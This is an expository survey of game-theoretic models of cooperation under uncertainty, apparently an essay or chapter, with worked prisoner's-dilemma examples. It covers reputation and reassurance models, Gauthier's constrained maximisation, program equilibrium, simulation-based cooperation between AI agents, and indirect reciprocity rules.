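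The ten-round induction needed nine layers of belief about rationality, and under this argument a gap in any one of them allows cooperation. The players also have a reason to keep quiet. If Ann told Ben that she had read the reference, and he believed her, the last doubt would disappear and both would lose the remaining cooperation. The 1982 paper sketches these cases and asserts that the earlier results carry over in outline, but it doesn't work out how many rounds of cooperation survive at each step.

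### Doubt about what the other player enjoys

It is odd to suspect someone of playing tit-for-tat, because a player who adds up the payoffs from each round, whatever those payoffs are, has no direct reason to punish a past defection. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a second model, in which Ann and Ben each allow a small probability that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, like the scrupulous Ben for whom exploitation was worth only 2.

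Uncertainty about each other's payoffs can sustain cooperation between two players until the last few rounds. If either player ever defects, the other concludes that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both defect from then on. A selfish player cooperates to avoid revealing its payoffs too soon.

The result requires each player to be unsure whether the other has ordinary payoffs. If everyone knows that Ann does, she will defect in round 10 whatever has happened before. Even a scrupulous Ben would rather defect than be exploited, so he will defect in round 10 too. Since nothing in round 9 can change what happens in round 10, the same reasoning leads both to defect in round 9 and in every earlier round.

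The other limitation, which the authors consider more important, is that the model also has equilibria in which long-run cooperation never develops. Even two scrupulous players who are certain of each other's scruples cooperate only if each expects the other to. But in the tit-for-tat model, every sequential equilibrium of a long game contains a great deal of cooperation. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then responds to what the other player does, whereas a player who merely enjoys cooperation may wait for a reason to expect the other player to cooperate.

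### How doubt can destroy cooperation

In both models the unlikely type is a cooperator, and selfish players gain by imitating it. If the unlikely type is a defector, doubt can reduce cooperation.

Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each player instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. Neither player now wants to exploit a cooperator, because that brings only 5. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If Ann thinks that Ben will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 6p to her and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p). She cooperates if p is at least one half.

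Even two people who both want to cooperate can find this condition hard to meet if neither knows how much the other values mutual cooperation. Suppose each knows their own value, v, and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 4.9 to 6. A player cooperates only if v is at least 4 + 1/p, where p is the probability they assign to the other cooperating. Players with values below 5, who make up only one eleventh of the population, defect whatever they expect. Because everyone has to allow for them, players with values just above 5 defect too. Everyone then has to allow for those players as well.

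| Players defect if they value mutual cooperation below | Chance that the other player cooperates |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.91 |
| 5.10 | 0.82 |
| 5.22 | 0.71 |
| 5.41 | 0.53 |
| 5.88 | 0.11 |
| any value | 0 |

After the fifth step, the chance of cooperation is below one half, which is too low for even a player with a value of 6 to cooperate. Everyone therefore defects, although ten players in eleven would have cooperated if they had been sure their partner would too.

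Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two countries that decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each country knows its own cost of building, c, and a country that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a loss, d, which is greater than any possible cost. A few aggressive countries have costs so low that they would arm even against a peaceful rival. Let F(c) be the probability that a country's cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, the only equilibrium is for every country to arm, however rare the aggressive ones are. A country that expects every lower-cost country to arm faces an expected loss of F(c) × d if it stays unarmed, so it arms if that loss outweighs its own cost.

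The condition holds when costs are spread evenly, as in the table, but fails when low-cost countries are rare enough. If ten players in eleven had values very close to 6, the chain would stop at its first step, since they would face a 0.91 chance of cooperation and need a chance only slightly above one half. So a small chance of meeting an aggressor destroys cooperation only if there is also a continuous range of nervous players between the aggressors and the peaceful majority.

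The distrust must also be mutual. If everyone knows that Ben values cooperation at 6, Ann can expect him to cooperate as long as he sees at least an even chance that she will. There is then an equilibrium in which Ben cooperates and Ann does too, unless she is one of the few who value cooperation below 5. Making one player's preferences public can therefore preserve a cooperative equilibrium in this case, whereas in the second model of Kreps and colleagues, making it public that one player was selfish eliminated one.

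Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which exchanging messages can help two countries avoid an arms race, even though every type of country wants the other side to stay unarmed and so has a motive to claim to be peaceful. If every type made that claim, neither side would learn anything. In this equilibrium, normal countries and very tough ones send a friendly message, while fairly tough ones, which care most about matching what the other side does, send a hostile one. If both messages are hostile, neither country arms, because each has learned that the other is tough but not an aggressor. If one is hostile and the other friendly, both arm. If both are friendly, only very tough countries arm, because the friendly group excludes the nervous, fairly tough countries and fear cannot spread through it. When aggressors are rare enough, exchanging messages reduces the chance of an arms race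 from certainty to almost nothing.

This shows that talk can help, but only with a good deal of coordination, because both sides have to understand that two hostile messages mean peace. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. A friendly message can also come from an aggressor. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one but had no intention of keeping to it.

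### Reassurance

A message is more convincing if an untrustworthy player would lose too much by sending it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

To adapt the running example to Kydd's argument, suppose a benign player values mutual cooperation at 6 and a hostile one values it at 3, and each player is benign with probability t. They play two rounds, with the usual payoffs in round 2 and payoffs s times as large in round 1. Benign players plan to cooperate in round 1, and to cooperate again in round 2 if both players cooperated in round 1. Hostile players plan to defect in both rounds.

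A benign player who follows this plan expects 6st in round 1 and 6t + (1 − t) in round 2. Defecting at the start brings s(4t + 1) and then 1, because the other player will take the defector for hostile. If t is below one half, the benign player is willing to cooperate as long as

s ≤ 5t/(1 − 2t).

A hostile player could fake goodwill in round 1 in order to exploit a benign partner in round 2. That is worth 3st + 4t + 1, against s(4t + 1) + 1 from defecting at once. The hostile player prefers to defect at once if

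s ≥ 4t/(1 + t).

| Chance that the other is benign | Smallest s at which hostile players don't fake | Largest s that benign players will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

In a single round at full stakes, a benign player needs at least an even chance of meeting cooperation, but a one-in-ten chance is enough if a preliminary round at half stakes comes first. However low t is, some range of stakes separates the two types, because both lose the same amount when exploited but only the hostile player forgoes a gain by not exploiting the other. Two benign players who have identified each other then cooperate in the last round as well, since neither prefers to exploit the other. Kydd's remedy therefore differs greatly from imitating tit-for-tat, where cooperation always breaks down before the end.

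Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all of them students. A computer assigned each player benign or hostile payoffs and told both players the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes of the first round varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second.

As the stakes rose, cooperation became a better signal that a player was benign. Benign players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the first round at the lowest stakes, and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. As Kydd's theory implies, benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than it implies, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. When the chance of meeting a benign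 partner was one third, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

That shortfall makes the first step riskier than the table above suggests, because the calculation assumes that every benign player takes it. If many hold back, a player who cooperates first is more likely to be exploited and may mistake a frightened partner for a hostile one.

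### Starting small

Partners who interact over many rounds can raise the stakes gradually. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, studied partners who are unsure of each other, jointly decide how much is at stake, and individually choose whether to cooperate or betray. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson found that two partners of the good type, who could cooperate if they knew each other's types, can still do so however pessimistic they are at the start. Starting small limits what a good partner can lose while learning the other's type.

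The difficulty is deciding how fast to raise the stakes. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) examines a version in which one player, call her Ann, sets the stakes each round and the other, Ben, either cooperates or betrays her. If Ben cooperates, each gets the stakes, s. If he betrays her, he gets x times s and the relationship ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating forever at constant stakes is worth 10s to him, so he is a bad type if x is above 10.

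Suppose x is 12. Ben can betray Ann now for 12s, or cooperate now and betray her next round at the new stakes, s′, for a total worth s + 0.9 × 12s′. He prefers to betray her now only if s′/s is at most 11/10.8, so the stakes can grow by less than 2 per cent a round and take about 38 rounds to double. If Ann raises them faster, he waits to betray her at higher stakes, and she learns nothing from his cooperation in the meantime. If x is 20, she can raise the stakes by 5.6 per cent a round and he will still betray her at once. So the most tempted partners expose themselves first, and slightly untrustworthy ones can take a long time to detect.

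These models have no known last round, and a good type cooperates because the relationship has a future. If Ann and Ben are certainly both selfish and have ten rounds left, starting small doesn't help them, because neither could turn out to be a good type.

When players know which round is last, starting small works only if some of them are willing to cooperate in that round. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson tested this in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, using a prisoner's dilemma that each pair played exactly twice, with a fixed total of stakes divided between the two rounds. Their theory assumes that some people will cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to do so, and that people differ in how likely is enough. Moving some of the stakes to the second round means that a player gives up less by cooperating in the first and has more to gain from a partner's goodwill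 in the second. Moving too much makes first-round cooperation weaker evidence that a player will cooperate again, and makes defecting in the second round more tempting.

Pairs earned most when about 60 per cent of the stakes were in the second round, whether a computer chose the division at random or the players proposed it themselves. Players who could propose a division moved towards this one with experience. They also earned more with it than players who were assigned it at random, even though they were never told whose proposal the computer had used. It is still unclear why choosing the stakes should help, but people can evidently discover the benefit of starting small without anyone explaining the theory.

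### The choice of unusual type

The most serious objection is that this conclusion may depend entirely on which unusual type the players suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that, by choosing the type, they could obtain almost any outcome the folk theorem allows in a game without end, however small the type's probability.

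In the unfair arrangement that the folk theorem allowed, Ann always cooperates and Ben defects every second round, which gives Ann an average of 1.5 per round. The game now has a known last round, and each player allows a probability of 0.1 that the other is a stickler. A stickler follows this pattern as long as both players have kept to it, and defects in every round after either departs from it.

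When n rounds are left and it is Ben's turn to cooperate, a selfish Ann can keep to the pattern until Ben breaks it. She then gets at least 1.5n if he is a stickler, which has probability 0.1, and at least n − 1 if he isn't, so her expected total is at least 1.05n − 0.9. If she defects, she gets at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, or n + 4. She therefore keeps to the pattern while more than 98 rounds remain. Ben gains more from the pattern, so he keeps to it as well. In a game of ten thousand rounds, they would follow this lopsided arrangement almost throughout, for the same kind of reason that they cooperated when the suspected type was a tit-for-tat player.

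Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* that suspecting an opponent of always cooperating or always defecting does not change how selfish players behave in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ann gains by defecting on an unconditional cooperator in every round, so Ben has nothing to gain by pretending to be one. For Ann's suspicion about Ben to support cooperation, the type she suspects must make its later moves depend on hers.

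So a small doubt about Ben's type gives Ann a reason to cooperate only if she suspects particular types, and the theory doesn't determine which ones she should suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin partly answer this by pointing out that some types are more believable than others, so one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking what type it requires. Tit-for-tat does well by this test because it is a simple rule, it won Axelrod's tournament, and people who return favours and resent betrayals are familiar. A person committed to letting Ben exploit them in every second round is much harder to imagine.

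Weinstein and Yildiz address a different complaint, that the suspected types are "crazy" because no single-round payoffs could motivate them. They show that a player who maximises the sum of such payoffs can have beliefs that make tit-for-tat the only reasonable plan. However, their construction requires players who do not know their own payoffs, and it works for any plan. It could make a stickler rational as easily as a tit-for-tat player, so it does not help Ann choose between them.

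They also prove that a small chance of different payoffs can support cooperation only if the difference is large. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, if everyone knows that the true payoffs are very close to those in the table, constant defection is again the only equilibrium, however long the game is. Suspecting that exploitation is worth 4.9 to Ben instead of 5 gives Ann no reason to cooperate, because he would still defect in the last round whatever she did.

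A better defence would explain where tit-for-tat players come from. *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (Guttman, 1996) puts rational players into an evolutionary model of the finitely repeated dilemma, which generates the uncertainty that Kreps and colleagues had assumed. The model also implies that voluntary cooperation should be more common where people seldom move, which researchers can check against real societies.

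## The case for cooperating with agents disposed to reciprocate

In the tit-for-tat model, a selfish Ben imitates a reciprocator while enough rounds remain and then takes his 5. The philosopher David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that Ann does better to be a reciprocator than to pretend to be one, even if she and Ben will meet only once. If he is right, a last round is much less of a problem, because cooperation in it doesn't depend on later rounds.

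### Gauthier's two kinds of agent

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the higher expected payoff, so it defects in a single dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates if it expects to get more by doing so than it would get if nobody cooperated. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, stresses that this test compares cooperating with mutual defection, not with what the agent could get by defecting now. In the running example, cooperating is worth 3 times the chance that Ben cooperates, and mutual defection is worth 1. If Ann is a constrained maximiser, she therefore cooperates when she puts that chance above one third, and otherwise defects.

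Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, and that a share r of the population are constrained maximisers. If Ann is one too, she gets 3 with each of them and 1 with everyone else, an average of 1 + 2r. A straightforward maximiser always gets 1, because nobody who sees his disposition will cooperate with him. Ann should therefore be a constrained maximiser if there are any others.

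People are not that easy to read, so Gauthier made a second argument for agents he called translucent, whose dispositions others can often, but not always, detect. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and is exploited.

| | Ann meets a constrained maximiser (chance r) | Ann meets a straightforward maximiser (chance 1 − r) |
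|---|---|---|
| **Ann is constrained** | 3 with probability p, otherwise 1 | 0 with probability q, otherwise 1 |
| **Ann is straightforward** | 5 with probability q, otherwise 1 | 1 |

A constrained Ann averages 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q, and a straightforward Ann averages 1 + 4rq. The constrained disposition is better when 2rp is greater than 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by 2rq gives

p/q > 2 + 0.5(1 − r)/r.

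| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must be greater than |
|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.06 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 1/10 | 6.5 |
| 1/100 | 51.5 |

The threshold never falls below 2, however friendly the population, because exploiting someone yields 4 more than mutual defection, while cooperating with them yields only 2 more.

*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) refines the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation. Ann might recognise Ben as a constrained maximiser while he fails to recognise her, so she gets 0 and he gets 5. In the running example, such accidents slightly help Gauthier's case, because the two average 2.5, whereas each would have got 1 if neither had recognised the other.

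But Franssen also objects that the argument works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff describes the same difficulty as an inconsistency, because Gauthier's agents know that other people's actions respond to their own, yet treat other people's dispositions as fixed. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so that the ratio is 4. The constrained disposition then does better if more than one fifth of the population already has it, and worse if fewer do. If everyone can choose, a population can settle at either extreme, and someone surrounded by straightforward maximisers has no reason to be the first to change.

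### Faking the disposition and acting on it

Parfit (2001) objects that it would be better still to look like a constrained maximiser without being one, because people who seemed trustworthy but were really prudent would be admitted to agreements and could break them whenever that benefited them. Gauthier replied that we are too translucent for this and would sometimes fail to hide our intentions. His reply depends on how well people can detect each other's dispositions. A perfect faker is as likely to win Ann's cooperation as a true constrained maximiser, which makes q equal to p, and a p/q ratio of 1 is too low in any population. For Gauthier's reply to succeed in the running example, fakers must win cooperation less than half as often as honest reciprocators do, and even less often when reciprocators are rare.

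A second difficulty arises even if nobody can fake a disposition. Suppose that Ben has seen Ann's disposition and has already cooperated. She can now get 5 instead of 3 by ignoring her disposition. Gauthier answered that if it is in Ann's interest to have a disposition, it is rational for her to act on it, even when the act leaves her worse off. Critics object that a disposition Ann can't switch off would explain why she cooperates without making it rational, and that if she can switch it off, she now has a reason to. Ben can work this out too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why he should expect her to carry out an intention that she would gain by dropping.

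The argument also has a gap even when agents can see each other's dispositions perfectly. Mintoff points out that two constrained maximisers who recognise each other may still both defect, as two scrupulous players could, because each is waiting for a reason to expect the other to cooperate. Defining a constrained maximiser instead as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers would be circular, and nobody could use that definition to find out who has the disposition.

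The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a different property. In his version, a constrained maximiser is ready to return cooperation when moving second, and in the simultaneous game cooperates with anyone else who has that readiness. Ann can now ask a question about Ben that makes sense on its own, which is whether he would help with her harvest if she helped with his first.

### An agent that exploits the generous

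The philosopher Peter Danielson dealt with the problem of following through on a disposition to cooperate by modelling agents as computer programs. A disposition is then an algorithm that determines a player's moves, and the player can't reconsider it during the game. Danielson wrote a program that approximates constrained maximisation, cooperating if the other program would cooperate in return. He also wrote a stricter program, the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only when that is necessary to get the other program to cooperate.

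In the running example, a program in the left column gets these payoffs against each opponent:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the constrained maximiser here, and it does better against unconditional cooperators. This is awkward for Gauthier, who wanted to show that moral behaviour is in an agent's own interest. He compares only two dispositions, and once agents can also choose Danielson's reciprocal cooperation, it is in their interest to exploit unconditional cooperators. Other agents could change that by refusing to cooperate with anyone who exploits them, but they would then be defending third parties, and Gauthier gives them no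 reason to do so.

### Programs that read each other

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which people might really hand such a choice to software. Two charitable funds each have a final $10,000 to allocate. Every dollar either fund spends on global warming gives both funds 2 units of value. Every dollar a fund spends on cleaning its own town's streets gives that fund 3 units and the other nothing. If both spend on global warming, each gets 4 per dollar, and if both clean streets, each gets 3. If only one cleans streets, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and because the money is their last, neither fund can reward or punish the other later.

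Now suppose each fund publishes the program that will make its decision, and each program can read the other before it chooses. The funds are the players, and they choose the programs, which then choose the moves. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this arrangement in 2004 and called a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a program equilibrium. Several others had found the same basic idea earlier, beginning in the 1980s.

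The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if they match and defects otherwise. With the payoffs of the running example, Ann and Ben get 3 each if both submit this program. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. So neither gains by switching, even though they play only once. Tennenholtz extended the method to prove a folk theorem, which shows that programs can also sustain many unequal outcomes.

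This test fails if the texts differ at all. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that an extra space is enough to break it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they match, cooperate; otherwise defect" also breaks it. The two charities' programs would be unlikely to match by accident, since each would contain code for its own charity's causes.

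Looser checks of an opponent's code are open to the kind of faking Parfit described. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

### Proof and simulation

It is better to test what the other program will do. Mihály Bárász and colleagues in 2014, and Andrew Critch in 2019, studied programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. A result in logic called Löb's theorem keeps two such programs from getting stuck waiting for each other, which is the problem Mintoff found in Gauthier. According to the theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement.

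If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' source code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Given enough time to search, each program finds that proof and cooperates. The two programs need not have the same source code, and neither can be exploited as long as the system proves only true statements.

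Oesterheld's own proposal, published in 2019, requires no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Without that chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Because of it, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain averages 100 levels if ε is 0.01. The program at the deepest level cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on back to the top. Two of these programs therefore always cooperate with each other.

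If Ben submits a program that always defects, Ann's cooperates only with probability ε. He gets

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is no more than the 3 he could get by cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2. At ε = 0.01 he gets only 1.04.

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose Ben's program defects with a small probability d. Ben gains 2 whenever it defects on a cooperator, which raises his average by about 2d. But Ann's program copies the defection with probability (1 − ε)d, and Ben then gets 0 instead of 3, which lowers his average by about 3(1 − ε)d. Occasional defection therefore raises his average overall if ε is greater than 1/3. At ε = 1/2, a program that defects half the time averages 3.125 instead of 3. Two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium against every alternative only if ε is at most 1/3. This is easy to satisfy, and a designer who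 doesn't mind long simulations can make ε much smaller.

### Agents that might themselves be simulations

In a program equilibrium, agents act through programs fixed in advance. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study agents that can instead make the best choice available when they act.

Suppose Ann and Ben are now AI agents who watch a simulation of themselves playing the dilemma before they play it. If they watch only one simulation, they still defect, because afterward both know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do.

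Now suppose that the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so do the agents inside that one. To keep this from going on for ever, the device has a 1 per cent chance of failing to start each new simulation. An agent who has watched 30 nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or part of a 31st that someone else is watching. The chance that it is real is 1 per cent.

Suppose both agents care only about the real payoffs and follow the grim strategy, defecting if they have seen any defection in the simulations. If Ann defects and is real, she gains 2. If she is in a simulation, both real agents will see her defect and will defect too, so the real Ann gets 1 instead of 3. Her expected gain from defecting is 0.02 and her expected loss is 1.98, so she cooperates. More generally, she cooperates as long as the chance of refusal is at most one half. This matches the 0.5 threshold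 for the discount factor because, as Kovarik and his co-authors prove, the arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game.

The possibility that Ann is a simulation answers the objection that Gauthier's agent has no reason to follow through. Because she may be one, cooperating is the better choice for her at the time she makes it. But the agents also face the same unfair equilibria as in the repeated game. One agent could use the grim strategy to force the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

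Simulations also use computing time, and a firm limit on their number brings back the problem of the known last round. If the device can run at most 20 nested simulations, an agent that has watched 20 knows it is real and defects. By backward induction, agents at every level below defect too. Kovarik and colleagues show that such a limit makes the arrangement equivalent to a finitely repeated game in which only the last round counts.

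The effect is different when running a simulation lowers the payoff of the agent who runs it. In Hume's harvest, suppose Ann decides first whether to help, and Ben has a program that will decide whether to return her help. She can give up 0.1 of her payoff to run the program beforehand. She wouldn't check a program that was certain to return her help, but if she never checked, Ben would use one that took her help and got him 5. In equilibrium, she checks half the time and otherwise helps without checking, and with probability 0.9 Ben uses the program that returns her help. She averages 2.7 and he averages 3, compared with 1 each if she couldn't check. This kind of equilibrium exists as long as checking lowers her payoff by no more than two thirds of a point, and Ben returns her help less often as that reduction grows.

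In the simultaneous dilemma, however, Ann has no use for a one-way check, because defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever she learns. Simulating Ben can tell her whether he is trustworthy, but it gives her no reason to be trustworthy herself. Oesterheld's program and the nested simulations avoid this problem because each side checks the other.

### Reasoning from similarity

Even if Ann cannot read Ben's program, she may know that it is a copy of her own, or nearly so. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that few people ever face such an opponent, but copying is normal for software. Ben's program will probably make the same choice as Ann's. Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who reason like this should cooperate, and called the idea superrationality.

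Let m be the probability that Ben makes the same choice as Ann, whichever she makes. If she cooperates, she can expect 3m. If she defects, she can expect m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m. Cooperating looks better if m is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71.

Whether Ann should use these numbers is one of the main disputes in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so it favours cooperation. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. It recommends that Ann defect, even against an exact copy of herself, because her choice doesn't cause Ben's. Philosophers have argued about this conflict since Robert Nozick drew attention to it in 1969, and the prisoner's dilemma alone won't settle it.

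The argument is less useful to people. Oesterheld notes that it is hard to tell how similar even a brother is, and a probability of 0.71 is a lot to expect with a stranger. The argument also does not guarantee that copies of a learning program will cooperate in practice. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite research in which one common learning method behaves more like causal decision theory and others more like evidential decision theory, so the outcome may depend on how the designers trained the program.

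### Inferring the disposition from behaviour

Most agents can't read each other's code or assume that they are copies of each other. In the 2025 paper *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues model an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which has to infer what its partner is like. It multiplies each other player's payoff by the probability that the player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, then adds the result to its own payoff.

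In one game, Bob can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3. If he puts the probability that she is a Reciprocator at B, giving is worth 3B − 1 to him, so he gives if B is above one third. The model starts B at 0.5, so Bob gives to a stranger. The threshold is higher in the running example. If Bob is certain that Alice will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3B to him and defecting is worth 5, so he cooperates only if B is above two thirds.

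Bob revises B by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of explanations that predicted what he has seen. Suppose that apart from Reciprocators, there are only selfish players and altruists who value everyone's payoff as much as their own, and Bob gives each of these two types a probability of 0.25. Suppose also that nobody makes mistakes and Alice moves first. If she gives, Bob rules out the selfish type, and B rises to 0.67. If she keeps her money, she must be selfish. But if she keeps it after Bob has kept his, she may be a Reciprocator who has concluded that he is selfish. Bob therefore has to consider what Alice believes about him to tell a justified defection from a selfish one, whereas tit-for-tat would treat both the same way.

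Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put these types into simulated populations of ten, in which types that earned more tended to spread. Every interaction had different payoffs, and players sometimes took an action by mistake. With an error rate of 2.5 per cent, selfish players did best when each pair met once or twice, and Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three times or more. With nine meetings, Reciprocators beat selfish players at any error rate below 30 per cent. When each pair met only once, Reciprocators could do well if enough players saw what happened. But Reciprocators were less robust to errors in what players saw, and selfish players won once observers got 7.5 per cent of actions wrong.

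In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator also beat tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies under most of the conditions tested. It sustained cooperation in shorter games and at higher error rates.

The Reciprocator doesn't look ahead. It values its partner's payoff now, so it will cooperate in a round it knows is the last if it is confident enough about the partner. This makes it a good test of Gauthier's idea, but the paper describes no competing type that behaves like a Reciprocator until the last round and then defects, which would be a more dangerous rival than those in the simulations. Nachbar had criticised Axelrod's simulations for a similar gap, and such a rival could plausibly spread here too.

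### Who passes each test

All these agents cooperate only with partners who qualify, but they turn away different partners who would have been willing to cooperate.

| Test | Who passes | Willing partners it turns away |
|---|---|---|
| Same code | Exact copies | Any cooperative program with a different text |
| Same outcome, by proof | Programs that the tester can prove will cooperate | Programs whose cooperation is too hard to prove |
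| Same outcome, by simulation | Programs that cooperate when the tester runs them | Programs that cooperate only with their own copies |
| Same disposition | Agents that reciprocate as the tester does | Unconditional cooperators |

The same-code test is the least defensible in whom it excludes, because it rejects programs that behave identically to the tester but have different code, and both sides are worse off as a result. The outcome tests are much better at finding willing partners, and the simulation test fails mainly when the other program is itself too strict. For example, if Oesterheld's program meets one that compares texts, it finds that the other program defects and so nearly always defects too, although each would have cooperated with a copy of itself.

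An agent that tests its partners may profit from excluding unconditional cooperators, or altruists. The Bayesian Reciprocator stops valuing an altruist's payoff once it is sure that she is one, so its designers call it a "parochial cooperator". Danielson's reciprocal cooperator treats her the same way. Yet she is trustworthy by any ordinary standard, since she would certainly return cooperation. She passes Campbell's version of the disposition test because she would return cooperation when she moves second. A test would exclude her only if it required a partner exactly like the tester, or one who would retaliate.

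A known last round matters less under all these tests because the agents settle or reveal their last move before play begins. Suppose Ann and Ben submit programs for all ten rounds, and each program cooperates in every round if the other is a copy and otherwise defects in every round. They get 30 each. If Ben instead submits a program that defects only in round 10, Ann's program detects the difference before round 1 and defects throughout, so he gets at most 10. Backward induction can't start, because it assumes that each player can still choose freely in round 10.

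That protection lasts only as long as Ben can't replace his program after Ann's has read it. If he can replace it before round 10, she must again rely on his character, and the induction applies again if it is common knowledge that both are selfish. Ann also needs to know that Ben will play the program he showed her. People have no source code to publish, so anyone deciding whether they qualify, including an AI system, has to rely on imperfect signs such as past conduct, and q will not be zero.

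## The case for judging agents by their record

When agents can't read each other's code or intentions, they can look at how others have behaved. In the tit-for-tat model, Ann learned little from Ben's long record, because a selfish Ben and a reciprocating one behave alike until near the end. But a record can affect how Ben behaves even if it reveals nothing about his character. If Cara will treat Ben according to how he treated Ann, he has a reason to treat Ann well, even if he and Ann never meet again. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity, because the return for a good deed comes from someone other than the person who benefited.

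The usual model of judging agents by their record is the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Paying counts as cooperation and refusing as defection. Observers judge the donor good or bad and later use these judgements to decide whom to help. "Good" and "bad" here mean only good or bad standing under some rule.

In the examples below, helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 5. Two players who are donors to each other at the same time face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 4 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 5. (The running example isn't quite a pair of donations, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector.) The models assume there will always be more rounds, because a known last round makes even a perfect public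 record useless among players known to be selfish.

### Three rules for judging a donor

Under image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced in 1998, donors are good if they help and bad if they refuse, whatever the recipient's reputation. Under standing, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, donors are good unless they refuse a good recipient. Stern judging also makes donors bad if they help a bad recipient. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that this rule evolved in a simulation in which groups as well as individuals competed.

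| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

### Why a rule needs justified defection

Suppose everyone uses image scoring, and Cara has to decide whether to help Dan, who has never helped anyone. Refusing makes her payoff 1 higher in this round. But the next donor she meets will know only that she refused someone and will refuse her, so she will miss out on a benefit of 5. She does better to help Dan as long as the next round counts for more than a fifth as much as this one. Everyone else has the same incentive, so Dan keeps receiving help. Uchida and Sigmund (2010), in *The competition of assessment rules for indirect reciprocity*, point out that image scoring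 is inconsistent in this way, because people lose their good reputation for refusing those it rates as bad.

If people refuse bad recipients anyway, accidents destroy cooperation. Suppose that everyone acts as donor once per round, always trying to help good recipients and refusing bad ones, that 5 per cent of intended donations fail, and that observers judge each donor by their latest act. Under image scoring, a donor is good after a round only if the recipient was good and the donation went through. The share of good people therefore shrinks by 5 per cent each round. It falls below one half after 14 rounds and keeps falling towards zero, although the population contains no defectors. Each accident gives a bad name to the donor, then to whoever refuses that donor, and so on.

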